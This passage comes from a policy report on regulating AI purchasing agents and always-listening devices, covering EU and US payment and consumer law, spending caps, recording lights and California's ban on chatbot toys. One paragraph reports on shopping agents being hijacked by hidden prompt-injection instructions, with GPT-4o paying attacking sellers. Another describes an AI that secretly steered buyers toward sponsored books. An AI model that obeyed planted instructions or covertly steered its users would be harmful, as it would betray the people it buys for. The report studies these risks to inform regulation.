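| Sales calls to people who have not agreed to them | Prohibit |

The last row is the only case in which the agent would be barred from calls altogether. Unwanted calls offer most recipients little benefit, and one company's software can make thousands at once. US consent rules already come close to this prohibition.

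The other two prohibitions leave the agent free to explain a currency trade or remind a tenant of a deadline. They stop a company from relying on speech for the one step where a misunderstanding could be disastrous and hard to reverse. A regulator would still need evidence that customers make serious mistakes at that step. If sending the terms a day earlier prevented most of those mistakes, the rule for financial products could become a condition of access, like the one for loans.

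Present evidence does not justify banning voice-only agents for insurance and ordinary loans, because a written follow-up addresses the main weaknesses of speech. The contract should not go ahead until the customer has opened the follow-up or chosen an accessible alternative, such as a recording of the terms and a second call the next day, with a human available to answer questions.

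## Apply the steps to agents that buy

A customer who orders by voice at least hears the price before agreeing to it, but a purchasing agent can choose a product, accept the terms and pay while its owner is asleep.

Few agents do this yet. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for some American subscribers, who approve each payment with a check such as Face ID. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases later, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute tools to merchants. *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, 2026) reports European research in which most consumers were comfortable with an AI's shopping advice but not ready to let it control their money.

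Developers can make almost any purchasing agent ask before it buys, so a regulator has little reason to ban such agents altogether. It is harder to decide when an agent may buy without asking.

### From instruction to refund

Suppose a woman in Cologne tells her agent to spend at most €40 on a water filter for her coffee machine. The agent compares several shops, orders a filter through one shop's API for €38.90 including delivery, and pays with her stored card. The filter arrives two days later and does not fit.

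| Step | What EU law assumes | What happens here |
|---|---|---|
| Price | She sees the product and total price directly before ordering | The agent receives them as data, and she knows only her own limit |
| Duty to pay | She presses a button that says she must pay | The API has no button |
| Correction | She can find and fix mistakes before she orders | The agent checks its own work |
| Payment | She approves the amount and the payee | Her bank may ask her, or may use an exemption |
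| Record | She receives a confirmation she can keep | The shop may send it only to the agent |
| Refund | She decides whether to withdraw within 14 days | She keeps this right but has to notice the mistake |

The agent may well have read every term the shop supplied, which few people do. Busch considers this an advantage because software can search long disclosures for the points that matter to its owner. But the order-button rule requires the customer to acknowledge a duty to pay, and he considers it unclear whether an agent can do this on someone's behalf. On the strictest reading it cannot, so customers could refuse to pay for anything an agent ordered, and shops would have good reason to turn agents away.

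In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, took a more practical view of a related question when it threw out an order that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, the court held that the user who directs the agent is the person accessing Amazon's systems under the federal law against computer hacking. If European courts reasoned the same way about contracts, the woman's instruction would bind her. That seems sensible, since no shop can do business with customers who may disown every order, but it would not ensure that she knew the price.

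Her €40 limit partly makes up for this, because she knows the most she can pay, which a Dash Button customer did not. The parcel also alerts her to the purchase, and her 14 days to withdraw start only when it arrives. If the agent had taken out a subscription to a website, no parcel would have alerted her, and the 14 days would have started immediately. For hotel rooms and event tickets on particular dates, EU law gives no right to withdraw, so a mistake can cost her the full price.

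### Approving the payment

European payment law adds its own confirmation step. When a customer pays online, the second Payment Services Directive generally requires her bank to check at least two independent proofs of her identity, such as her phone and her fingerprint. Her approval must apply to one amount and one payee, and it lapses if either changes. If the woman has to approve a payment of €38.90 to the filter shop in her bank's app, she sees the total price in time to refuse.

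However, the bank can skip the check for payments of up to €30, until they reach €100 in total or five in a row. Other exemptions cover shops on the customer's list of trusted payees, repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and some payments of up to €500 that look unlikely to be fraudulent. The rule also does not apply to individual payments that a shop collects under an earlier agreement with the customer. If the agreement did not specify the amount and the shop took more than she could reasonably have expected, she has eight weeks to ask for a refund.

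These exemptions make sense for detecting stolen cards, but they do little about a mistaken agent, because an order for the wrong filter from a reputable shop looks normal to a bank. A regulator who relied on payment approval as the second channel would therefore have to switch off some of the exemptions when an agent is buying, or accept that many small purchases will go through unseen.

British law treats a payment as authorised if the payer consented in the way agreed with the bank. If an agent's purchase falls outside that consent, the payment provider usually bears the loss, unless the payer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. In a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026, the Treasury asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability should change for agents. It had not published a response by mid-November, according to Chargeflow.

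### American rules on mistakes

In the United States, the customer's protection depends partly on the type of card. Regulation E covers debit cards and bank transfers. A customer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two business days of learning that her card is missing loses at most $50, but if she reports it later, she can lose $500 or more. If she gives her card to a relative who spends more than she allowed, however, the transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank the relative may no longer use it.

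Regulation Z limits a customer's loss on a credit card to $50, but only if the person using the card had neither actual nor apparent authority. An agent carrying the customer's own payment details might well appear to have authority.

Neither regulation mentions AI agents, and Chargeflow found no guidance on them from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for both. If a court treated an agent like the relative, a customer whose agent ordered ten printers instead of one could not recover the money as an unauthorised payment. She would have to rely on the shop to accept the nine extra printers as returns. She would have a stronger claim if a criminal had hijacked the agent, because she had never authorised the criminal.

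Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, lets an individual cancel the effect of a mistake she made while dealing with a seller's automated system if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used them. The seller cannot remove this right by contract.

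Someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page clearly qualifies. But if her agent turns 1 into 11, no individual has made a mistake in dealing with the seller's system. And if that system asked the agent to confirm the quantity, the seller can say it offered a chance to correct the order, even though no human saw the request. Section 14 of the same Act lets two automated systems form a contract even when nobody has reviewed what they did, so the Act helps make the order binding but gives the customer little help in undoing it.

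### Signed mandates and Visa's rules

Payment companies have concentrated on collecting better evidence of what the customer wanted. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol in 2025 and gave it to an industry standards body, the FIDO Alliance, the following April. The protocol records the customer's permission in a *mandate*, a digitally signed message. A customer who is present can sign the finished basket with its price. If she will be away, she can sign instructions in advance that specify, for example, a product, a maximum price and an expiry date. Any later change to the mandate invalidates the signature, so a bank can compare the order with what she approved.

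A mandate for "one water filter, at most €40" would prove that buying 11 filters exceeded her permission. It would not help with a filter of the wrong size if she never specified the size, and a signature cannot show that she read the mandate.

Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 add duties for companies that run purchasing agents. Chargeflow reports that these companies must obtain the cardholder's consent and verify her identity before acting on payment instructions, give those instructions an expiry date, and follow only the criteria she sets. They must also keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. That is long enough for most card disputes, but a European customer's legal guarantee on a coffee machine lasts two years.

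The most controversial part of the rules makes the cardholder responsible for anything the agent's provider does. Cardholders can still dispute payments through the existing procedure, and a private network cannot take away their rights under Regulations E and Z. But the rule puts responsibility on the person least able to prevent mistakes. The provider chooses the model, decides how much to test it, and can see the same error recur across thousands of orders. A better rule would make the provider refund purchases outside a signed mandate and leave the cardholder responsible for purchases within it.

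### Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is an 11 November proposal for an EU regulation that would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Article 26 would be the first EU rule written for software that concludes contracts for consumers. According to Legal 500, it covers a shop's own assistant as well as an independent agent that buys from many shops, and the definition is wide enough to include a machine that reorders household supplies unprompted.

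When consumers first use such a system, they would have to choose one of three settings:

- the agent asks them to confirm every contract
- it asks them to confirm only some contracts, according to criteria they set, such as a maximum price
- it never asks.

Consumers could change the setting at any time. Whenever the agent asked for confirmation, it would first have to present the key information about the contract. The proposal permits full autonomy, and the recitals add that consumers who choose it keep their other rights.

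However, if the provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose this and obtain confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. An agent funded by commissions would therefore have to ask before each purchase, unlike one funded by subscriptions, which could buy by itself.

This gives providers a good reason to charge their users instead of the shops. But it may cover more cases than the Commission intends. Suppose an agent's provider takes the same 2% fee from every shop. The fee rewards buying over not buying, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one shop over another. On a plain reading, every purchase would still need confirmation. A supermarket's assistant that reorders milk from the same supermarket might also have a permanent conflict of interest. The Parliament and the Council should decide whether they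 want that result, because people who have to approve every milk order may stop reading the requests.

Senator Mark Warner's AI Agent Act, a bill in the US Senate, addresses the same conflict differently. It would require large platforms to admit outside agents and to keep their own agents loyal to the user, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* (2026). CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* adds that Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents. A duty of loyalty protects people who never read a disclosure, but to enforce it a regulator has to prove that an agent was disloyal, which is harder than checking whether it asked the user.

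Article 26 also excludes financial services, so an agent that moves savings or trades currency would fall outside it. Article 27 relaxes some information duties when both sides of a transaction are automated. That is reasonable if the agent passes the important facts to its owner, but risky if nobody sees them.

None of this is law yet. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the cross-border cases it handles. The EU's Digital Services Act took 23 months from proposal to entry into force. If this regulation takes as long, Article 26 would start to apply around October 2029.

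### How agents buy the wrong thing

Experiments in 2025 found that purchasing agents made different mistakes from human shoppers. Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and let agents from several companies choose products. Moving a product to another place on the page changed how often the agents bought it, and the preferred place differed between models. The agents tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to favour those the shop endorsed. Small changes to a product's description could significantly increase its sales.

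Microsoft researchers simulated a market, Magentic Marketplace, in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The customers' agents often took the first acceptable offer, so sellers gained much more from being fast than from being good. Some sellers hid instructions in their messages, a technique called *prompt injection*. GPT-4o sent all its payments to these sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack.

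Both of those models are now far behind the best ones, and resistance to this kind of attack has improved quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded 23.6% of the time against its browser agent without special defences and 11.2% with them. By November it reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model in a different test. But an attacker can put the same hidden instruction in front of a million agents, and a 1% success rate would still mean 10,000 successful attacks. Busch notes that EU law has well-developed rules against manipulating people but none that protect agents.

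A different problem arises when the agent works as intended but its provider has been paid to recommend certain products. In an experiment published in 2026, Francesco Salvi and colleagues asked people to choose a book through a search page or a conversation with an AI that was secretly promoting certain titles. About 61% of those who talked to the AI chose a promoted book, compared with 22% of those who used the search page. Most did not notice the steering, and labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference.

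This is a problem for Article 26, which relies on disclosure and confirmation to handle conflicts. A confirmation request shows the customer one product and its price. She can reject a filter that costs too much, but she can't tell that a better one existed unless the agent shows it to her. A tester could detect steering by giving an agent the same 500 shopping tasks twice and changing only which shops pay its provider. If its purchases shift toward the shops that pay, the agent is steering its users, regardless of what it discloses.

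The tester should also give the shopping lists to people, because an agent's 2% error rate would be a reason for caution if people made mistakes in 0.5% of orders, but a reason to welcome agents if people made mistakes in 4%.

### Do people read what they approve?

Confirmation protects customers only if they read the request. The best recent evidence comes from programmers. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. This shows how routine approval can become, though it does not prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been fine.

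In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the coding agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that many had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. Shoppers could similarly review a weekly list of purchases, provided they can still cancel the purchases.

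Older research on computer security warnings supports the concern about fatigue. Anthony Vance and colleagues showed people warnings on their phones over three weeks and found that people heeded the warnings less over time. The decline was smaller when the warnings changed in appearance. A purchasing agent could therefore make an unusual order look different from a routine one, for example by asking the customer to type the amount if it is more than three times her normal spending.

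The planted-error test for supervisors of AI systems would also measure confirmation fatigue if the tester compared how many wrong orders customers catch in the first week and in the tenth. This experiment matters more than another survey about trust in AI, because the value of every confirmation rule depends on whether customers keep catching errors.

### What confirmation is worth

Suppose an agent places 40 orders a month, eight at €90 each and 32 at €15 each, for a total of €1,200. It spends 2% of the total on the wrong things, and the customer recovers half of that money through returns and refunds. She catches 60% of the errors she is shown. These figures are invented, but a regulator could measure each of them.

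The expected loss is *V* × *w* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *s* × *c*), where *V* is total spending, *w* is the share that goes wrong, *r* is the share of the loss she recovers, *s* is the share of spending she checks, and *c* is the share of errors she catches when she checks.

| Setting | Orders to confirm | Spending checked | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 0 | €0 | €12.00 |
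| Only the €90 orders | 8 | €720 | €7.68 |
| Every order | 40 | €1,200 | €4.80 |

Checking the eight large orders saves €4.32 a month, or 54 cents each. Checking the other 32 saves only another €2.88, or 9 cents each. If each check takes 20 seconds, the customer saves the equivalent of €97 an hour on the large orders and €16 an hour on the small ones. Many people would reasonably choose not to check the small orders.

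Fatigue strengthens the case for selective confirmation. If 40 confirmation requests a month bored the customer so much that she caught fewer than 36% of errors, she would lose more than if she had checked only eight orders carefully. A law that required her to confirm every order could leave her worse off than the middle setting in Article 26.

### One very large mistake

The same average loss, €12 a month or €144 a year, can come from very different risks. In one group of 100,000 customers, everyone might lose €144 a year through small mistakes. In another group of the same size, 99,000 might lose nothing and 1,000 might lose €14,400 each, perhaps because the agent booked non-refundable flights for a large family reunion in the wrong month. Both groups lose €14.4 million, but most people in the first would hardly notice, while some in the second would be in debt for years.

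A spending cap reduces the second risk. With a limit of €150 per order and €1,500 per month, the agent could still place all 40 ordinary orders without asking, so the expected loss from small mistakes would stay at €12. But the flights would exceed the limit, so the agent would have to ask before booking them. Even if the agent spent the whole monthly allowance on the wrong things, the 1,000 affected customers would together lose at most €1.5 million that month instead of €14.4 million.

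A limit per order is not enough by itself, because an agent could split one large purchase into ten small ones. The monthly limit should count each order as soon as the agent places it, because a shop may not take the money until it sends the goods. The rule on naked access to stock exchanges also counts orders when they are placed. A subscription should count at its full cost for the minimum term, so a two-year contract at €30 a month would use up €720 of the limit.

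The bank or card network should enforce the cap. If the agent's own software enforces it, the fault that causes the spending may also disable the limit. The cap must also block orders automatically, which Knight Capital's limit did not do.

### Who wants new rules?

Busch favours gradual reform but thinks waiting is now riskier than acting too soon, because companies are already settling the technical standards. He would let an agent show fewer safeguards at the moment of purchase if its owner confirms each purchase, and would set stronger design rules for agents that buy on their own. These could include "circuit-breakers" that require a new confirmation above a certain value or for certain products. He would eventually build consumer rights into the protocols themselves, for example with a withdrawal API alongside the withdrawal button. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026)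 describes the Commission's proposal as an important response to changing markets if authorities enforce it consistently.

Article 26 does not require a circuit-breaker of the kind Busch suggested. If a customer gave her agent full autonomy on the first day, the agent would keep it until she changed the setting, however large the purchases became.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opposes new laws on AI agents for now. At a Reuters event in September 2026, he warned companies against using agents to escape blame and said audit trails would show what had happened, according to Chargeflow. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also relies on existing law. Its March 2026 guidance says consumer law applies to the actions of a business's AI agent as it does to those of its staff, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The guidance is not binding, but Davey and Derkacz, of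 the law firm Cripps, read it as a warning that the CMA will not accept an agent's autonomy as an excuse.

Existing law is enough when a company's agent gives a false price or hides a fee. It helps much less when an agent orders the wrong thing by mistake from an honest shop, because nobody has acted unfairly and the only question is who pays. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that rules meant for humans will slow the adoption of agents. Even so, in March 2026 it asked the CFPB to update Regulation E so that customers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected.

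Consumer and digital rights groups have said more about the Digital Fairness Act as a whole than about agents. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, the European consumer organisation BEUC supports the proposal because it sets clearer guardrails. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at EDRi, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much work to users. She compares its off switches for addictive features with cookie banners, which annoyed people so much that their irritation became an argument against privacy law. She left the rules on agents for separate analysis, as did Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

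Her comparison fits Article 26 fairly well. People would choose a setting on first use, when they know least about how well the agent works, and many would pick whichever option ended the questions soonest. Requiring a trial period of 20 confirmed orders would not help much. If 2% of orders are wrong, about two-thirds of customers would see no mistake in the first 20 and might conclude that the agent never makes mistakes. They would learn more from a published error rate for each agent, measured in independent tests.

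### When an agent should have to ask

Buying without confirmation is a setting, and the same agent can usually ask its owner to confirm by phone before it pays. The confirmation request comes in time for the owner to block the purchase, so the agent is not structurally incapable of carrying the safeguard. A regulator should prohibit the setting only for purchases where a mistake would be expensive and hard to undo.

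| Purchase | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Returnable goods within a cap that the bank enforces | Allow without confirmation, with a receipt sent to the customer |
| Groceries and other small orders that spoil | Allow within a low weekly cap |
| Non-refundable travel and tickets above a small sum | Require confirmation, or an earlier instruction naming the item, date and maximum price |
| Subscriptions | Require confirmation of the total cost and the renewal terms |
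| Purchases that the provider has a financial interest in | Require disclosure and confirmation, and show the best alternative |
| Payments that nobody can reverse, such as most cryptocurrency transfers | Prohibit without confirmation |
| Any purchase by an agent with no external spending cap | Prohibit without confirmation |

The earlier instruction in the third row matters because some purchases cannot wait for the customer to confirm them. Concert tickets may sell out in two minutes while she is on a plane. If she has signed a mandate for two seats on a particular night at no more than €120 each, she has already made the decision she would otherwise make when confirming the purchase. An instruction to "book something fun for my birthday", however, leaves nearly all of that decision to the agent.

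The payment method needs its own row because an agent told to find the lowest total cost may choose a new payment network that has lower fees but no right to dispute a charge. The customer saves a few cents on each order but doesn't learn about the lost right until a parcel fails to arrive.

Some people would find even these confirmations difficult. A man with a severe tremor or failing memory may use an agent because he struggles with screens, and repeated requests would bring back that problem. He could name a relative to confirm large purchases, or approve them himself by phone. The spending cap should still apply, since he may be less likely than other customers to notice a mistake in time to return the goods.

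## Apply the steps to always-listening assistants and talking toys

An always-listening assistant can harm bystanders as well as the person who chose to use it. For example, a pendant that takes notes on its wearer's lunch conversation might record a colleague's complaint about the boss. By contrast, when a purchasing agent orders the wrong water filter, the loss usually falls on the person who chose to use the agent.

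### What the devices hear and keep

A smart speaker's microphone is always on, but its software normally holds only a few seconds of sound while it checks for a wake word such as "Alexa". When it detects the word, it sends the speech that follows to the company's servers. Amazon used to let owners of a few Echo models have the device convert their requests to text and send only the text. It withdrew that option in March 2025 as it introduced a version of Alexa built on larger AI models.

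A note-taking pendant can't wait for a wake word, because it is meant to record conversations that aren't directed at it. It records for hours at a time, and a phone or server turns the audio into transcripts and summaries. Some companies then delete the audio and keep the text. In 2025 Amazon agreed to buy Bee, which makes a similar wristband, and Meta bought the pendant maker Limitless.

Smart glasses add a camera. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses can translate a menu or point the way to a bus stop, and they look like ordinary glasses to an untrained eye, according to Koever (2026), in *Kann man Überwachungsbrillen verbieten?*

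A speaker therefore records visitors mostly by mistake, a pendant records them by design, and glasses record them when the wearer decides to.

### Why the owner cannot consent for everyone else

The owner gets the notes or the video, while the bystander gets no benefit and risks having a private remark or an embarrassing moment end up in a searchable archive. The owner is also a poor judge of what other people would accept. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from a German technology industry association, cites a survey in which 43% of people aged 16 or over had used smart glasses or would like to, but 76% did not want others to record them with such glasses. At least 19% must therefore belong to both groups.

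Federal law and the laws of most states nevertheless accept the owner's consent alone, since they let one participant record a conversation without telling the others. About a dozen states, including California, generally require everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential. Even where one person's consent is enough, a pendant may be recording illegally if its wearer leaves it on the table and goes to the bathroom, because the wearer is no longer part of the conversation.

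A good argument for the one-person rule is that it lets an employee prove harassment or a tenant prove a threat. That argument supports a recording somebody makes for a reason much more strongly than it supports a device that records every conversation in case one turns out to be useful.

Germany is stricter. Recording someone's private speech without permission is a crime there, punishable by up to three years in prison. EU data protection law exempts purely personal or household activities, but the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that a home security camera filming the street did not qualify. An always-listening pendant worn in a café might not qualify either.

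In 2024 Limitless announced a "consent mode", in which its pendant would record a new voice only after that person agreed aloud. This is better than relying on the wearer, but to determine whether a voice is new, the pendant has to analyse it before the person has consented. It would also be difficult to get consent from bystanders, such as people at the next table.

### My Friend Cayla

On 17 February 2017 the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), Germany's telecommunications regulator, announced that it had banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll sold in German shops since 2014. As the lawyer Schwenke explains in *§ 90 TKG* (2017), the doll's microphone picked up speech from about a metre away and sent it by Bluetooth to an app on a phone within 10 metres. The app passed the recording to a server in the United States, which recognised the words and found an answer for Cayla to speak. Thuringia's data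 protection commissioner, the TLfDI (2017), identified the company receiving the conversations as Nuance Communications.

A pendant around Cayla's neck was supposed to light up when the microphone came on. It failed with some Android phones, and the app let users switch it off.

The Norwegian Consumer Council had complained about Cayla in 2016. The terms of use let the company share children's recordings with others and analyse them for advertising, and a stranger nearby could connect a phone to the doll without a password. Stefan Hessel, a law student at Saarland University, then examined Cayla and concluded that it was an illegal listening device, according to Spirit Legal's *Is the doll “My Friend Cayla” an illegal eavesdropping device?* The regulator reached the same conclusion and worked with distributors to take the doll off the market.

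The ban relied on section 90 of the Telecommunications Act. This section prohibited people from making, importing, selling or owning transmitters that were disguised as another object, or hidden inside an everyday one, and were therefore particularly suitable for secretly listening to people or photographing them. Intentional violations carried up to two years in prison. The legislature had passed the original rule in 1986 to deal with "mini-spies", such as microphones inside pens and cigarette lighters.

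Schwenke explains why the law covered possession. Victims of secret listening seldom discover it and can rarely prove it, and criminal courts give the accused the benefit of the doubt. A law that applied only once somebody had started listening would therefore catch few people. For the same reason, the regulator did not have to show that anyone had misused a Cayla doll.

This put thousands of parents in an awkward position. *Regulator tells parents to destroy 'spy' doll* (Conradis, 2017) reported that the regulator advised parents to destroy the toy. But the regulator did not ask shops for customers' names, planned no proceedings against parents, and left any criminal case to prosecutors. That was a sensible way to apply a harsh law to people who had bought a toy in good faith.

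### Could Cayla have complied?

Cayla had an obvious legitimate use, unlike a microphone in a cigarette lighter. Schwenke argues that this use could not exempt it from the law, because otherwise any maker of spy pens could avoid the law by adding a note-taking app. He is probably right about the loophole, but under his reading the recording signal may be all that separates a lawful assistant from a device that people may not own.

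He would have banned Cayla even if its light had always worked, because the doll's clothes could cover the pendant and children used to flashing toys might not understand the light. He thinks a clearer signal and a button or wake word to start the microphone would have prevented the ban. Mattel's Hello Barbie, for example, recorded only after a child pressed a button. Cayla's fault was therefore an ordinary defect, and Germany did not need to prohibit all talking dolls.

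BEUC's *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla* called on other EU countries to also ban the doll and warned that EU product law might not be able to deal with connected toys.

### Children's watches and the present law

In November 2017 the Bundesnetzagentur (2017) prohibited the sale of watches that let parents listen in on their children. The watches had a SIM card and were made for children aged 5 to 12. A parent could use an app to make the watch call a phone without the child noticing, and then hear everything around the child. The regulator found that some parents had listened to teachers during lessons.

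It was stricter with watch buyers than with Cayla buyers. If it identified watch buyers, it told them to destroy the watches and send proof. The stricter treatment is understandable because secret listening was a deliberate function of the watch. The fix was also simpler, since a watch can make ordinary calls and show a child's location without this function.

Section 8 of a newer law, the TDDDG, has replaced section 90. It presumes that a device is meant for secret recording if its recording function is "not clearly recognisable to the affected person" during intended use (DATUREX's unofficial translation, *§ 8 TDDDG*). This wording improves on the old law because it bases the test on what the bystander can recognise. Possessing such a device is still banned, although someone who inherits one may, for example, disable it permanently.

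The Bundesnetzagentur (2024) applies the rule to many products. A robot vacuum cleaner or pet feeder that can send sound or pictures to a phone must alert the people it records, for example with a light or a sound, and so must smart glasses. The regulator also found necklaces with hidden microphones on sale, which suggests that an AI pendant without a signal would be illegal too.

### The light on Meta's glasses

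German authorities disagree about whether Meta's glasses pass this test. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the telecommunications regulator saw no grounds for a ban because people could recognise the recording light. *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Hamburg's data protection authority took a pair apart, found the light only partly noticeable, and considered the glasses lawful only in exceptional cases. The Hamburg authority examined the first generation of the Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer, so its findings may not fully apply to later models.

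This dispute dates back to at least 2021, when the Irish and Italian data protection authorities asked Facebook, now Meta, to show that the light on its first camera glasses was an effective warning. The Irish authority said it had seen no evidence of thorough field testing.

The light may also stay off while the camera is working. Knake (2026), in *Meta's AI Modes Record Without the LED. Should Germany's Regulator Reconsider?*, found AI modes of this kind in Meta's own documents, and the regulator told him it could not yet assess them. Bitkom distinguishes recording an image from merely processing it for a function. This is reasonable when glasses translate a menu and immediately discard the picture. But a bystander can't tell whether they discard it, so the rule should require a signal whenever an image leaves the device or remains on it, whatever the company calls the process.

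Pressure for a ban has grown since then. Federal politicians and HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse, criticised the regulator's position (Nicolaus, *Nach CORRECTIV-Recherche*, 2026). In October an EU data protection authority said the glasses should give other people a clear warning (ntv, *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor heimlichen Filmaufnahmen durch Smart Glasses*, 2026). On 20 November Germany's upper house took up a bill on digital violence that would probably cover smart glasses. Bitkom's head, Bernhard Rohleder, supported the aim of preventing secret recordings but opposed a blanket ban (Bitkom, *Träger von Smart Glasses nicht unter Generalverdacht stellen*, 2026).

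### Do people notice a recording light?

In a 2015 experiment, Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues tested whether people notice the light on a laptop webcam. They switched on the light while participants did tasks at a computer, then checked who had noticed. They repeated the experiment with a more prominent signal.

| Task | Noticed the ordinary light | Noticed the improved signal |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the computer | 45% | 93% |
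| Working on paper in front of it | 5% | 59% |

Only one of these results would meet the 90% pass mark given earlier as an example for alerting bystanders. Better design raised the result from 45% to 93%, but the second row shows that even a good signal fails when people are looking elsewhere.

Groups are harder to warn than individuals. If each of four people has an independent 45% chance of noticing a light, all four will notice it only 4% of the time. If each has a 93% chance, all four will notice it 75% of the time. In practice, one person who notices the light may warn the others.

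Someone talking to a person wearing the glasses looks at their face, so they may notice the light more easily than they would on a laptop. But a person walking past in bright sunshine has only a second or two to see it. The German authorities could settle much of their disagreement by testing both situations with people who do not know about the glasses. They should also ask what people think the light means, since anyone who mistakes it for a battery indicator has not been warned.

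### How often speakers record by mistake

Daniel Dubois and colleagues twice played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows to popular smart speakers in the United States and Britain, and counted how often the speakers activated when nobody had said the wake word. The highest rates they reported were 0.95 times an hour, or 1.43 times per 10,000 words. On some devices, a tenth of these false activations lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to capture several sentences.

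A speaker that activates by mistake 0.95 times an hour would do so almost 1,400 times a year if it heard four hours of talk or television a day. If a tenth of those activations lasted 10 seconds or more, about 140 would be long enough to reveal something private.

Another 2020 study, by Lea Schönherr and colleagues, found more than 1,000 phrases that could set off speakers by mistake. Alexa, for example, responded to "unacceptable" and "election", and Siri to "a city". These results are six years old, so a regulator would need to repeat the tests on current products. The tests would be cheap to repeat because a laboratory can play recordings to dozens of speakers at once.

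Accidental recording is an ordinary defect because a company can reduce it by making the software stricter about what counts as the wake word. The speaker will then miss more real requests, so companies have a commercial reason to tolerate some accidental recordings. A regulator could set a limit, such as one false activation per 100 hours of speech, and require the speaker to play a tone whenever it starts sending sound. Schwenke also warns against letting owners choose their own wake word, since someone could pick a common word like "and".

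### What signals and deletion can achieve

| Measure | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Shows for as long as the recording lasts | People who are blind, looking elsewhere or behind the wearer |
| Sound | Reaches people who are not looking | Anyone who arrives after the sound, unless it keeps repeating |
| Deleting the sound after transcription | Prevents anyone from replaying a voice | The transcript can reveal the same secrets |
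| Processing on the device and keeping nothing | Prevents leaks and later misuse | Bystanders cannot check that it happens |

A sound is a good way to alert people that someone is taking a photograph, which is why phones sold in Japan and South Korea have long made a shutter noise. It would work poorly for an always-listening pendant, because a beep every minute would drive the wearer to disable the sound.

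People also disable lights. In October 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was charging about $60 to disable the light on Meta's glasses, which normally refuse to record if the light is covered. A light that shares a circuit with the camera is harder to bypass than a software-controlled one, but the circuit needs careful design. In 2014 Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway showed that they could keep the light off on some older MacBooks by reprogramming the camera.

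Schwenke suggests a fair way to divide responsibility. A product is itself illegal if the manufacturer supplies an off switch for the light or leaves a fault that an average user can easily exploit. An owner who tapes over the light or cuts a wire has made an illegal device. Manufacturers can meet this standard, and a camera isn't unlawful just because someone could tape over its light.

A recording signal is useful mainly because it restrains the many wearers who would not want to be caught filming and gives bystanders a chance to object or leave. It will not stop a determined spy, who can buy a hidden camera instead.

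Processing speech on the device protects people in a different way. Schwenke wrote that section 90 did not cover devices that turned speech into text themselves and could not transmit the sound. He thought such devices were unlikely to appear soon, but phones now routinely transcribe speech themselves. On his reading, a hidden device that transcribed everyone in a room and sent only the text might have escaped the old law, an absurd result. A better exemption would cover devices that neither keep nor send anything a bystander said.

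### California's ban on chatbot toys

Toys with modern AI raise a further problem because their main user is the person least able to understand the device. California's governor approved Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), prohibits making, selling, or possessing for sale any toy that includes a companion chatbot. Since ordinary California laws take effect the following January, the prohibition will last four years, ending on 1 January 2031.

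A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes smart speakers that neither sustain such a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A toy is a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The first version of the bill covered toys for children aged 12 or younger, and a later one covered toys for anyone under 18.

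Unlike the old German law, SB 867 does not make it illegal for a family to own the toy. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 867* (2026).

The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1. The advocacy group Children Now sponsored it, and supporters included California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics and the consumer group CALPIRG. The Civil Justice Association of California thought the definition of a toy was too vague. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew that a product broke the law, but the final text does not include that protection.

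### What the toy tests found

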